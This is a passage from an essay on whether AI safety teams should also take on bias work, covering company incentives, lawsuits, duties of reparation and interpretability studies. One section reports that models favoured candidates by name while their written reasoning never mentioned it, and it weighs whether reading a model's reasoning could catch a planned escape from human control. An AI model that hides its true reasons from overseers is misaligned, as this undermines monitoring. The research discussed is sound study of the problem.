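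So the need for insiders in both fields doesn't defeat the objection, as long as the company has far fewer people on bias than on alignment. That assumption is the weakest part of the objection. The 2 and the 20 are invented, and companies rarely publish real figures. The numbers that have come out are for mixed teams, such as the 30 people at Microsoft in 2020, whose last project was about artists, or the 90 at Google, who work on everything from responsibility to nuclear weapons. If a company had 20 people on each, this formula would give it no reason to prefer a bias hire.

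Under logarithmic returns, a company that considers alignment ten or a hundred times more important than bias should assign fewer people to bias, but not zero. With 2,000 technical staff and only these two problems to work on, it would still assign about 20 people to bias under the hundredfold view. They needn't belong to the safety team, but people working on bias outside the company can't take their place.

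## Who bears the harm from a biased model, and who owes the remedy

The second main objection to the neglectedness argument is that a developer bears some of the harm its own models do. Rejected applicants sue, embarrassing outputs frighten customers and investors, and governments can refuse to buy a product or fine the company that sells it. A company with a biased model on the market therefore has a reason to work on bias, however many people study it elsewhere.

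There is also a moral version, in which the company owes a remedy because it did the harm, even if nobody can force it to provide one.

### Small rates and very large numbers

In September 2026 OpenAI said that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026), a report by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ. With that many users, a fault that shows up in one chat in a thousand affects a great many people.

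OpenAI researchers have measured a fault that occurs about that often. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel et al., 2024) tested whether ChatGPT treats users differently because of their names. The researchers took about 1.1 million English prompts from paying subscribers, written between late 2023 and 9 January 2024. For each prompt, they generated answers for invented users whose names suggested different genders or races, such as John and Amanda, and kept everything else the same. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, then compared the answers without seeing the names and judged whether the difference reflected a harmful stereotype. They tested six models on 66 kinds of task and reported how far the rate of harmful stereotypes exceeded what chance would produce.

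The rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% on randomly chosen chats. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the worst of the six models, went above 2% when the prompt asked for a story, while the other five stayed under 1% on every task. OpenAI's public summary, *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), gives "around 0.1%" overall and up to about 1% in some domains on older models. The figures are compatible because each domain averages over several tasks, and story-writing had the highest rate.

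The table turns the 0.1% into a number of chats. The researchers found that ChatGPT knew the user's name in about 15% of chats. The number of chats per user is an assumption.

| Chats per user each week | Share of chats where ChatGPT knows the name | Rate of harmful stereotypes | Affected chats each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.1% | 1.2 million |
| 1 | 15% | 0.1% | 180,000 |
| 10 | 15% | 0.1% | 1.8 million |
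| 10 | 15% | 0.01% | 180,000 |

Even 180,000 a week is more than nine million a year. These figures show that a tiny rate can produce a large number, but they aren't estimates for 2026, because the rate comes from English-speaking subscribers and from models that OpenAI has since replaced.

The rate is also less certain than its decimal places suggest. GPT-4o agreed with human raters more than 90% of the time on gender. If it was wrong in even 5% of cases, its mistakes were fifty times as common as the stereotypes it was counting, and the estimate is sound only if mistakes in opposite directions cancelled out. GPT-4o agreed with human raters less often on race, where it also found fewer stereotypes, perhaps because there were fewer or because it missed some.

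According to OpenAI's summary, under 1% of name-based differences in answers reflected a harmful stereotype. If that figure and the 0.1% describe the same chats, the name changed the answer in more than 10% of them. Most of those changes were harmless or a matter of taste. For example, users with female-sounding names more often got stories with female protagonists, which some may have liked.

The harm in a typical case is therefore small, and OpenAI accepts that individual users are unlikely to notice it. The company still measures the differences because rare patterns can do harm in the aggregate. One fix to the model also reaches every user. If five people halved the rate in the table's second row, each of them would prevent 18,000 stereotyped answers a week.

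Hiring involves fewer cases than chat, but much more is at stake in each. Eloundou and colleagues studied how ChatGPT treats its users, not how it judges other people. OpenAI's usage policies bar customers from using its models for high-stakes automated decisions about others, but that doesn't stop every employer. If a screening tool had the gap of 2.12 percentage points that Gao and colleagues measured in GPT-3.5, a million Black applicants would get about 21,000 fewer phone screens than a million equally qualified White applicants.

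### Lawsuits

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, says that companies using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, in several cases within hours. In 2023 he sued Workday, the software vendor, but none of the employers. His case, *Mobley v. Workday*, is the first broad legal challenge to the algorithms in AI screening software.

American employment law mostly regulates employers, and Mobley doesn't claim that Workday was going to employ him. He and the applicants who have joined him argue that Workday acted as the employers' agent because they had delegated part of their screening to it. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin accepted this as a valid basis for a claim, as Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* explains, but she dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. The remaining claims rest mainly on disparate impact, the legal theory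 that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it screens out a protected group at a higher rate without a good business reason. Under this theory, the applicants don't have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to sue Workday together over age discrimination, and by October 2026 more than 15,000 had joined, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). Workday tried to have later additions to the suit thrown out, but on 22 June 2026 Lin let most of them stand, according to CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools*. These include a claim that the software penalises signs of illness or disability, such as gaps in employment history. She also held that California's law could apply to applicants and jobs in other states, because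 Workday allegedly did the screening from its Californian headquarters. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age group and to refuse the applicants' request to sue as a class over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes Workday's brief, which describes the company as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says two different companies built the three features in dispute, each customer switches them on and configures them separately, and most customers never used one of them. Lin plans to hear the class question in March 2027. She hasn't decided whether the software discriminates, and Workday denies that it does, but the case shows that a vendor can spend years in court over alleged bias.

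It is less clear that a frontier developer would be held liable in the same way. The claim against Workday depends on employers having given it the specific task of sorting applicants. A company that sells access to a general-purpose model, and whose terms forbid this use, is less directly involved. If Workday had built its tool on another company's model, the applicants would still have had an easier case against Workday. The rulings so far leave open whether they could also hold the model's maker liable. This difference no longer applies when a developer sells its own hiring product, and OpenAI announced plans in 2025 for a platform that matches workers with employers.

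### Reputation

Public embarrassment brings a remedy much faster than a court does. In February 2024, people began sharing Google Gemini images that showed America's founders as Black and a racially mixed group of German soldiers from the Second World War. Within days, Google paused the model's ability to draw people. Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive in charge, explained that engineers had tuned it to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for requests where a range made no sense. Shares in Google's parent company fell about 4% the next Monday, although investors may have had other worries too. Google began restoring the feature six months later, starting with paying subscribers.

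Google bore a large cost for a fault in one feature because anybody could see the fault by looking at a picture. A rejected applicant can't detect bias from the rejection email, which would read the same if the software had been fair.

Embarrassment also gives a company a reason to hide a biased output without fixing the bias. After Google's photo classifier labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015, the company stopped the app from using the label, and it was still blocking the word more than two years later. The Gemini pictures came from an attempt to correct a bias, since image models tend to draw mostly White people when the prompt doesn't specify race. A manager could conclude from the affair that the company needed people who understood bias better, or that the safest course was to leave the subject alone.

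### Procurement and regulation

In 2025 the US federal government lowered companies' costs for some biased outputs and raised them for others. On 23 April President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces job discrimination law, to stop using disparate impact. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that the EEOC's guidance on AI in hiring, which the agency had cited in supporting Mobley's case against Workday, is also gone. An order can't abolish disparate impact, because Congress wrote it into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. The private lawyers in Mobley's case are still using it, as the defence lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* point out. The order removes the government as a possible opponent for companies and leaves the costs of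 enforcement to people who have been turned down for jobs.

In July 2025 Trump signed another order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful about history and science and don't build in partisan or ideological judgements. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as one such ideology. One of its examples is a model that changes the race of historical figures. If a vendor breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for shutting the system down.

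A developer that wants federal contracts now has a financial reason to look for a different kind of bias from the one most fairness researchers study. The work still partly overlaps, because the same paired test can detect both the older gap and some newer models' preference for Black names. A company that tests in both directions is prepared for whichever bias a given administration objects to.

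The European Union's AI Act treats software that filters job applications or rates a person's creditworthiness as high-risk. The provider of such a system must, among other duties, examine its data for bias, and can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved them to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover. A firm that turns a general-purpose model into a screening system generally becomes the provider under the Act, so the duties will fall first on that firm.

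The companies responsible bear some of the harm, but how much depends on who is in government, how visible the fault is, and how many other firms stand between the model and the person it hurts.

### If the company pays, its commercial teams will do the work

A supporter of narrow safety teams can accept all of this and use it to support their own view. If bias costs a developer money, its product managers and lawyers will want it fixed, so people who chose safety work in order to do good should work on problems that companies have no commercial motive to fix. A commenter on an effective altruist forum made a similar suggestion, that present-day problems are most worth working on in very widely used products whose makers have little incentive to fix them. The commenter's example was recommender systems, the software that decides what people see next on social media and video sites.

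The name study is evidence for this reply, because OpenAI ran and published it without anyone needing to persuade an alignment researcher to give up other work. OpenAI says the method is now part of its standard tests and will inform decisions about releasing new models.

The logarithmic rule can show how far the reply goes. Suppose that R people working on bias in a company's models prevent harm worth S × ln R, and that the company would have borne only a share b of that harm as a cost. It hires until the next person saves it no more than they cost, w, which happens when b × S/R = w. The company therefore employs bS/w people, and one more would prevent harm worth S/R, or w/b.

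With invented figures, let S be $100 million and let each person cost $500,000 a year. If the company bears all the harm, it hires 200 people, and the next one would prevent about $500,000 of harm, which only matches their cost. The reply is then right, and an altruist should work on something else. If the company bears only 5% of the harm, it hires 10 people. It won't hire an eleventh, even though that person would prevent about $10 million of harm, twenty times their cost.

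The answer depends on b, which looks low for hiring and lending. Eloundou and colleagues could find stereotypes only by generating the answer that a user with a different name would have received. Ordinary users don't see that answer, and applicants don't see the decision on an otherwise identical applicant with another name. Mobley suspected the software only after a very long run of rejections. There has been little litigation over these tools, and CNA reports that experts attribute this partly to applicants not knowing when an employer uses AI. US lenders have to tell rejected borrowers why they were rejected, but the reasons don't show whether a similar borrower from another group got the loan.

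People who suspect discrimination face the cost of proving it. Hoff (2026), in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*, reports the applicants' argument that individual suits are unrealistic because the case is so expensive and complex. Workday has asked that, if Lin breaks up the age group, its members remain free to bring their own cases. If the applicants are right about the expense, most of the group's 15,000 members would never bring one.

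A company also has most reason to look after the people who pay it or might leave for a rival. Job applicants aren't Workday's customers, and they can't choose a fairer program to screen them. In the name study, which covered ChatGPT's own users, stereotyping fell between GPT-3.5 and the models that followed. Over a similar period, the racial gap that Gao and colleagues measured in hiring decisions often reversed instead of disappearing. The two studies used different tests on partly different models, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect if companies mostly fixed what their own customers might notice.

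Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* compares the safety documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. It concludes that a risk tends to stay on a company's list if it is measurable, severe and auditable, and if tracking it doesn't put the company at too great a competitive disadvantage. Its main example is persuasion, the use of a model to change people's beliefs. OpenAI's first safety framework, in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside biological weapons. OpenAI dropped it in April 2025, after limiting the framework to harms such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In May 2026, OpenAI included a related category, harmful manipulation, in a document it wrote to meet new legal duties in California and the EU.

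Bias would fail the same severity test, because it does a little harm to each of many people. The persuasion case also suggests that law can raise b where the market doesn't. But that case is one category at one company, and OpenAI admits that its work on manipulation is still exploratory.

Companies have also cut this work just when they should have been thinking about the consequences of a biased product, as Microsoft did with its ethics and society team.

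The incentive reply still has some force when the same formula is applied to catastrophic risk. No company can pay out more than it owns, so a developer would bear only a tiny part of the harm from a disaster that killed millions. For that kind of harm b is close to zero, and someone who wants to do what the market won't has a better reason to work on AI control than on biased hiring. But companies would fund much ordinary alignment work even with no altruists on staff, because customers pay for chatbots that follow instructions. Applying the reply consistently would therefore move people out of commercially useful alignment research as well as out of bias work. The reply also doesn't depend on how many academics study fairness, so it can't support the staffing claim.

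### The duty of whoever caused the harm

The moral version of the objection doesn't depend on how neglected bias work is. A plumber who floods a flat can't refuse to fix the damage because there are plenty of other plumbers on the street. She can hire one of them to do the repair, but she has to pay for it. On this view, a developer whose model turns people away because of their names owes them a remedy, however many researchers work on bias.

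In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the philosopher W. D. Ross distinguished a duty of beneficence, which is to make other people's lives better, from a duty of reparation, which rests on a wrong that one has done oneself. The neglectedness argument is about how to carry out beneficence efficiently. S/R is written for an impartial chooser who has harmed nobody and so has nothing to repair. A company with a product on the market isn't in that position, and if it uses S/R as its only guide, it treats a duty of reparation as if it were a duty of beneficence.

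The company owes more than reparation, because a deployed model keeps making decisions, and a developer that knows about a bias and leaves it in place is still doing the harm. Most people think it is worse to injure someone than to fail to help them, and Ross likewise regarded the duty not to harm others as more binding than the duty to help them.

Effective altruists have a reasonable answer to the claim that a company owes a remedy to the people its biased model harms. Someone who cares only about results will say that a person's life goes equally badly whoever is to blame, and that a company may do more good by spending its money on preventing a pandemic than by compensating those people. But a plumber who floods a flat could likewise give the cost of the repair to a malaria charity and save a life, and the owner would still have a fair complaint. Staffing figures can't settle whether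 that complaint is decisive, because the disagreement is about ethics. Still, most people who work in AI companies accept duties of this kind in the rest of their lives, and the law recognizes them too.

Ross tied reparation to a wrongful act, and a developer may deny that it did anything wrong. It can say that the bias came from text other people wrote, and that it took all the care anyone knew how to take. This is a fair defence for a fault nobody could have foreseen. It gets weaker once somebody has published test results showing the bias, because the developer is then choosing to keep selling a model with a known defect. Since bias can change with the wording of the prompt, a developer may not know what its model does under a particular customer's instructions. It then probably owes a serious effort to find out.

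Responsibility also has to be divided. In a case like Mobley's, an employer chose the tool, a vendor built and tuned it, and another firm may have trained the underlying model. Each can say the others are responsible, as Workday does when it says that its customers make the decisions. But sharing responsibility doesn't eliminate it, and each owes something that reflects what it did and what it could have prevented. By that standard, OpenAI owes most for the stereotypes its own chatbot passes on to users. It owes less for a screening program that a customer built against its rules, although it would owe more if it knew that many customers were doing this and kept selling to them.

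Ross thought that a duty like the developer's duty to remedy harm from a biased model can give way to a weightier one. A developer might claim that its best people are all busy preventing a catastrophe. If that were true, it could be a good reason to leave bias work out, though one based on scale rather than neglectedness. But it is rarely true of a company with large revenues, which can usually hire a few people to work on bias without taking any from alignment.

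### Whether the duty reaches the safety team

The company trains, sells and profits from the model, so the duty to remedy its harms falls first on the company. If a hiring model is biased, the company's payroll clerks don't personally owe the harmed applicants a remedy, and neither does a researcher who studies whether models deceive their overseers and never worked on the hiring product. The company can meet its obligation through another group, as OpenAI said it was doing when it launched Superalignment.

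This seems right, so the moral version doesn't show that safety teams must do bias work. But it does rule out the defense that universities already do this work. A researcher can leave it to colleagues who have that job, but the company can't leave it to universities, because the universities didn't release the model.

A safety team can acquire a duty to remedy bias through its own work. A company's reward signal may have helped to cause the reversed racial gap that Gao and colleagues found, and at some companies the people who design the rewards sit on a safety team. If their reward made the model favour one group, they are responsible for the fault, and it would be odd for them to leave it to someone else as a separate subject. A safety team that must approve releases also shares responsibility if it knowingly approves a model that discriminates.

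The teams can be less separate in practice than on an organisation chart. Lilian Weng, who led much of OpenAI's safety research in 2024, co-wrote the name study with nine others.

The hardest case is a company where nobody is responsible for bias. That doesn't oblige every employee to become a bias researcher, just as a hospital that leaves its emergency ward unstaffed doesn't oblige each cardiologist to run it alone. But a cardiologist who knew about the empty ward would be expected to tell the management, even if the city had other hospitals. Likewise, a safety team should at least ask who is responsible for bias in the models it works on, and object if nobody is.

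## What bias work and alignment research give each other

According to the neglectedness argument, each position on a safety team that goes to bias work is one fewer for alignment. That holds only if the two kinds of work produce separate results. Critch thought fairness research helped existential safety politically, by making rules on AI companies easier to impose. Bias work can also help technically, when one experiment teaches researchers about both bias and alignment methods.

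### A hiring test with realistic details

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tests whether language models still screen job applicants fairly when the prompt resembles a real employer's. Samuel Marks works at Anthropic, and Adam Karvonen, an independent researcher, had a grant from Open Philanthropy, so this bias study came from people in AI safety.

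They started from two earlier tests. One consists of 116 short invented scenarios about decisions such as hiring and credit. The other uses real CVs from people in information technology, with the names changed to suggest a Black or White, male or female applicant. The model acts as a screening agent and decides whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt contained one of four warnings against bias, from a brief reminder of the law to a long statement of fair hiring principles. In these simple tests, the warnings kept the gaps between groups close to zero.

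When Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a passage about its culture from its careers page, the same warnings stopped working. With details about Meta in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured Black candidates over White ones by 6 to 9 percentage points. The gap for one open model, Mistral Small 24B, grew from 2 points to 11. The largest gap averaged across the four warnings was about 12 points, and the largest with any single warning was 15.

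All the gaps that appeared favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's text made little difference. Asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning before they answered removed the racial gap, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

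### Editing the model from the inside

What did work was a change to the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a text. Karvonen and Marks ran the invented scenarios through a model, averaged its activations for White and for Black candidates, and subtracted one average from the other. After some rescaling, this gave them a direction that tracks race. They did the same for gender. Then, whenever the model read a new CV, they moved its activations to the midpoint between the two groups:

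v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original activation, u is the direction (with length 1), v·u is how far the activation lies along u, and b is the midpoint. If White candidates averaged 4 along the direction and Black candidates 2, the edit would set every candidate's value to 3 and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

The edit cut the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership in the alumni network of a historically Black college such as Howard or a mostly White one such as Georgetown. Two of the four edited models lost less than half a point on a standard test of general knowledge, while the other two lost 1.1 and 3.7 points.

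Karvonen and Marks could edit only open models, because the method needs access to a model's internals. An employer who uses GPT-4o can't apply it, but OpenAI could. Karvonen and Marks also compared the edit with prompting but not with retraining, so it may not be the best fix. Their prompts mostly lacked detailed job descriptions, and they tested only two racial groups and two genders.

The study gives alignment researchers evidence that interpretability can fix a fault that instructions can't. This is useful because much interpretability research explains a model without changing its behavior.

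### Reasoning that leaves out the reason

Some safety researchers hope to catch misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Karvonen and Marks checked whether this would have caught the hiring bias. Using keywords and then GPT-4o, they searched the explanations of models with a significant gap for any mention of race or gender, and found none. They also tested Claude 4 Sonnet with its trained reasoning switched on, in a scenario where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. Changing the name changed the decision on 63 CVs, but none of the reasoning mentioned this effect.

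Bias tests are especially helpful to alignment research because researchers usually cannot tell whether a model's explanation of its decision is true. In paired CVs, only the name differs, so if the decisions differ consistently, an explanation that mentions only skills and experience is incomplete. A few of the 63 changes could be random, but a 10-point gap across a set of CVs is hard to put down to chance.

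Other tests gave similar results. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, a study of five models and eleven kinds of bias, found a correlation of less than 0.6 between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answer, so one accounts for less than 36% of the variation in the other. The problem also extends beyond bias. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time.

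Karvonen and Marks suggest a reason why the hiring result may not carry over to more dangerous behaviour. A model can screen a CV without much reasoning and then make up a justification. If a task is hard enough that the model has to work through it step by step, what it writes may be closer to how it reaches the answer. Planning a complicated escape from human control might be such a task, and if so, reading the model's reasoning would work better there than it does in hiring.

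### Removing gender from a job classifier

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced SHIFT, a method that deals with a problem common to bias and alignment. A system can learn the wrong lesson from its training data when the right lesson would have produced the same answers.

In one experiment, researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but showed it only male professors and female nurses, so it could have scored perfectly on those examples by sorting by gender. The biographies came from Bias in Bios, a dataset that other researchers presented at the 2019 Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency.

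Marks and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activations into features that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing. They found 67 features that affected the classifier's answers, looked at the texts that activated each one, and judged 55 of the features irrelevant to the person's job, many of them related to gender. They switched those 55 off, and in one version they also retrained the classifier on the same lopsided data. They then tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

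| Classifier | Gets the profession right | Answer matches gender | Accuracy on its worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Switched off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

An answer unrelated to gender would match it 50% of the time, so SHIFT removed nearly all of the bias. It did about as well as training on balanced data, without using any.

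This connects to alignment because developers often train models on human approval. On tasks that people can check easily, they approve of what they actually want, so the training data can't show whether the model has learned to win approval or to do good work. On harder tasks the two may differ, and a model could win approval with work that only looks good. Marks and colleagues cite this worry as a reason to want a method that needs no examples where the two differ. In their experiment, gender stands in for approval and profession for good work.

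The experiment used a language model that is tiny by current standards, Pythia-70M, which has about 70 million internal settings. The autoencoders also missed 1% to 15% of the variation in its activations. People can easily spot a feature that responds to "she" and "her", but a feature for seeking approval might be much harder to recognise. Still, the method remains in use as an example, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, describes it as a way to make targeted changes to a model.

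### Turning features up and down

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested whether engineers can control a model by turning its features up or down. The researchers adjusted each of 29 Claude 3 Sonnet features related to social bias and politics and measured the effect on bias, political opinions and general knowledge.

Turning up a model's feature for neutrality, or one for considering multiple perspectives, tended to lower bias in all nine categories of a standard test. The multiple-perspectives feature reduced age bias by 17%. Moderate adjustments did little damage to general knowledge, but larger ones could make the model useless.

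But the features also had effects that their labels didn't indicate. Turning up a feature labelled as awareness of gender bias increased gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. A feature about opposing abortion shifted the model's answers on immigration by 21.6%, while the feature about immigration shifted them by 3.9%. The labels describe the texts that activate a feature, and Anthropic concluded that they don't reliably predict the effects of turning it up.

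Turning down a feature labelled "deception" to make a model honest could have similar side effects. Bias was a good subject for discovering them because tests already existed for many kinds of bias. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applied the same technique to a standard safety problem, getting a small Microsoft model called Phi-3 Mini to refuse harmful requests. The model also refused more harmless requests, and its scores for factual recall and reasoning fell.

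Anthropic also found in some preliminary tests that rewording the prompt had effects about as strong and as precise as steering. This seems to conflict with the hiring study, where prompts failed and an internal edit worked. But Anthropic compared the two methods on questions about abortion and immigration, and Karvonen and Marks used a different kind of edit, so neither result refutes the other.

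### Safety methods that harm particular groups

Safety work can also cause bias. Silva lists papers from 2020 to 2025 which found that toxicity filters, hate-speech detectors, methods for making models less toxic, and alignment training had harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. The harm from filters probably comes from the same kind of mistake that SHIFT corrects. If labellers mark harmless African American English as offensive too often, a filter learns to treat the dialect as a sign of abuse. A model whose training data was cleaned with that filter would then learn less about how speakers of the dialect write.

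Hofmann and colleagues (2024), whose work Silva cites as evidence of covert racism, gave language models text in African American English and in Standard American English and asked about the person who had written it. The models associated speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, even though the prompts did not mention race. Training with human feedback, a standard alignment method, made the models' open statements about Black people more positive but left the prejudice against the dialect in place. A developer who checked only the open statements would have concluded that the training had worked.

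It is less clear whether newer models still do this. The hiring studies on more recent models found gaps in favour of Black candidates, but they signalled race through names and colleges. A model could favour an applicant with a distinctively Black name and still mark down one who writes in African American English. The most recent paper in Silva's list, from 2025, still found harm from alignment training.

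Safety researchers can easily miss these results. Of the 254 papers on race in Silva's count, only three described the harm in safety terms. Among 91 safety papers that evaluated models for harm and trustworthiness, none made race a central or substantial topic. The count covered only titles and abstracts, so some of these papers may discuss race in their full text. Even so, the people who build the filters mostly publish for different readers than those who study how the filters affect Black users.

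### Why joint work is rare

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations among people with at least two papers stayed within one community. Within each community, the share was lower: 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were with other ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher because each collaboration between the communities lowers both communities' percentages but is counted only once in the total. For every 100 collaborations between the communities, there were about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics.

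Roytburg and Miller found that 17% of collaborations crossed between the two communities. If people in two groups of similar size chose partners at random, about half would. The links also depend on a few people. Removing the 100 best-connected of the 4,564 authors lowered the share of collaborations that crossed to 14.2%, and removing the top 200 lowered it to 10.3%.

The three percentages fit together exactly if there are only two groups of authors, so the calculation probably left out the 2,328 authors whose papers mix safety and ethics, or assigned each of them to one side. These authors are the most likely to connect the fields, so the fields may be less separate than the 83.1% figure implies.

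Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied what papers were about instead of who wrote them. They collected 1,775 papers from two AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from safety organisations, and had a language model score how far each paper discussed the other field and how far it combined the concerns of both. About 95.4% did little of either, and only 59 papers did both. The scores are rough, because the researchers' own ratings agreed only moderately with the model's until they reread the disputed cases with its explanations.

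Their criteria also miss some useful exchanges, because a paper gets a low score if it borrows a topic or technique from the other field without discussing that field's concerns. SHIFT would probably count as a paper that ignores AI ethics, although it uses a dataset from an ethics conference and removes a gender bias. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also mapped problems that both fields work on, and it looks like one study could serve both fields on some of these.

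| Shared problem | Emphasis in AI ethics | Emphasis in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a model's decisions | Whether explanations are appropriate and people can act on them | Understanding, monitoring and controlling the model from the inside |
| Flawed tests | Whether outcomes are fair | Poor performance, misuse and uncontrollable capabilities |
| Unfamiliar data | Whether the system stays fair | Whether the system keeps working |
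| Human values | Drawing out the values of diverse people | Learning values from demonstrations and feedback |

Bias work and alignment research can share a problem without needing the same solution. A rejected applicant needs to know why the company turned them down, and a map of the model's internal features doesn't explain that. Most of the 59 papers that combine the fields are about values and governance. None dealt with protecting models from adversarial attacks, compared with about a fifth of the papers that kept to one field. Papers that engaged with the other field mentioned discrimination as a risk more often than the rest but offered methods for reducing it less often, though that difference could be chance.

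Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend studying how the safeguards of the two fields interfere with each other, and who gets hurt when they do. The toxicity filters are an obvious place to start. A safety team would have to do some of this work itself, since it knows which filters the company uses and can change them.

### How much the overlap is worth

The S/R rule can show how much a bias study must contribute to alignment to be worth as much as a full-time alignment project. In the invented example with 300 people on bias and 30 on alignment, one more person adds 1 unit in bias or 10 in alignment. If a bias study also contributes a share c of what an alignment study would, it is worth 1 + 10c, which reaches 10 only when c is 0.9. On the 2025 paper counts, if alignment is ten times as large a problem as bias, one more person adds about four times as much in alignment, and c has to be 0.75.

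That is a high bar. Karvonen and Marks's experiment may clear it, because an alignment researcher could have chosen to run that experiment for its own sake. An ordinary audit of one company's hiring software almost certainly doesn't. Alignment research also benefits bias work, since sparse autoencoders came from interpretability, and counting that benefit would raise the bar slightly. So the overlap gives a safety team a good reason to choose certain bias studies, but only a weak reason to take on bias work in general.

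The studies that suit alignment researchers best may do little for people harmed by bias. Marks and colleagues needed a task with known answers that were easy to check, so they used a classifier that told professors from nurses. No employer used that classifier. Anthropic measured bias with multiple-choice questions, which its researchers listed as a limitation. Even the hiring study tested models on CVs in a laboratory, and a company would still have to put the edit into its product and check what happened to real applicants. A safety team could publish ten studies like these and leave its company's own model as biased as before.

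It is also uncertain how much bias studies help with catastrophic risks, partly because the hiring bias may not be misalignment at all. A developer worried about accusations of racism against Black applicants might be content with a model that favors them, and the model would then be doing roughly what its training rewarded. But the prompts told the models not to discriminate and they discriminated anyway, so they failed to follow the user's instructions whatever the developer preferred.

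A more serious difficulty is that Karvonen and Marks knew what they were looking for. They could find the direction for race because they had examples of Black and White candidates to compare. Somebody looking for a hidden goal in a model doesn't have examples with and without the goal, and may not know what the goal is. SHIFT is meant for cases where nobody knows the unwanted signal in advance, but it still depends on a person recognising the signal on sight. The models in these experiments also had no reason to hide a bias from the researchers, as a model trying to deceive its overseers would.

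## What happens when each institution leaves the work to others

The last step of the neglectedness argument is that other people will cover bias. One team can safely rely on this if its departure hardly changes the total amount of bias work. But if many institutions rely on it within a few years of each other, each is counting on people who are about to stop doing that work too.

### Ten institutions

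Suppose ten institutions each have a group working on bias, and each will stop that work if at least three others are continuing it.

If the institutions decide one at a time and always know how many are left, the first sees nine others and leaves, the next sees eight and leaves, and so on until one of the last four sees three others and leaves. The remaining three each see only two others, so they stay, and the rule works as intended.

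Suppose all ten decide in the same month, using a count from the year before. Each reads the count correctly, sees nine others, and applies the rule correctly, so they all leave and nobody works on bias.

Real institutions would fall somewhere in between. The table shows what happens if they decide in groups, with a fresh count after each group.

| Institutions deciding at the same time | Institutions left at the end |
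|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 |

If all ten institutions leave, nobody will be working on bias at the next count, and the rule will then imply that all ten should return. Returning would take much longer than leaving, because a manager can close a team in a week but needs years to build one.

The S/R rule can mislead people in the same way, because it gives the value of one person when everyone else stays. In a field of ten people, each can calculate that leaving would reduce the field's value by about S/10, so nine departures seem to reduce it by about 0.9 × S. Under logarithmic returns, going from ten people to one actually reduces it by S × ln 10, or about 2.3 × S.

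Institutions that can't see each other's decisions could each decide partly at random whether to keep working on bias. If each of ten institutions had a 30% chance of staying, three would stay on average, and the chance of losing all ten would be just under 3%. But there would be a 38% chance that fewer than three stayed. It would be more reliable for three institutions to commit publicly to staying and assign enough staff and money that the others could verify the commitment.

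A supporter of the neglectedness argument can answer that nothing like this has happened to the field as a whole. Ethics papers nearly quadrupled between 2020 and 2025, so academics haven't been leaving. This is a good answer for research, but the example is more relevant to institutions that can do things academics can't, such as testing a model before release or writing rules that companies must follow. Only a few such institutions exist, and several narrowed their remits in the first half of 2025.

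### The British institute

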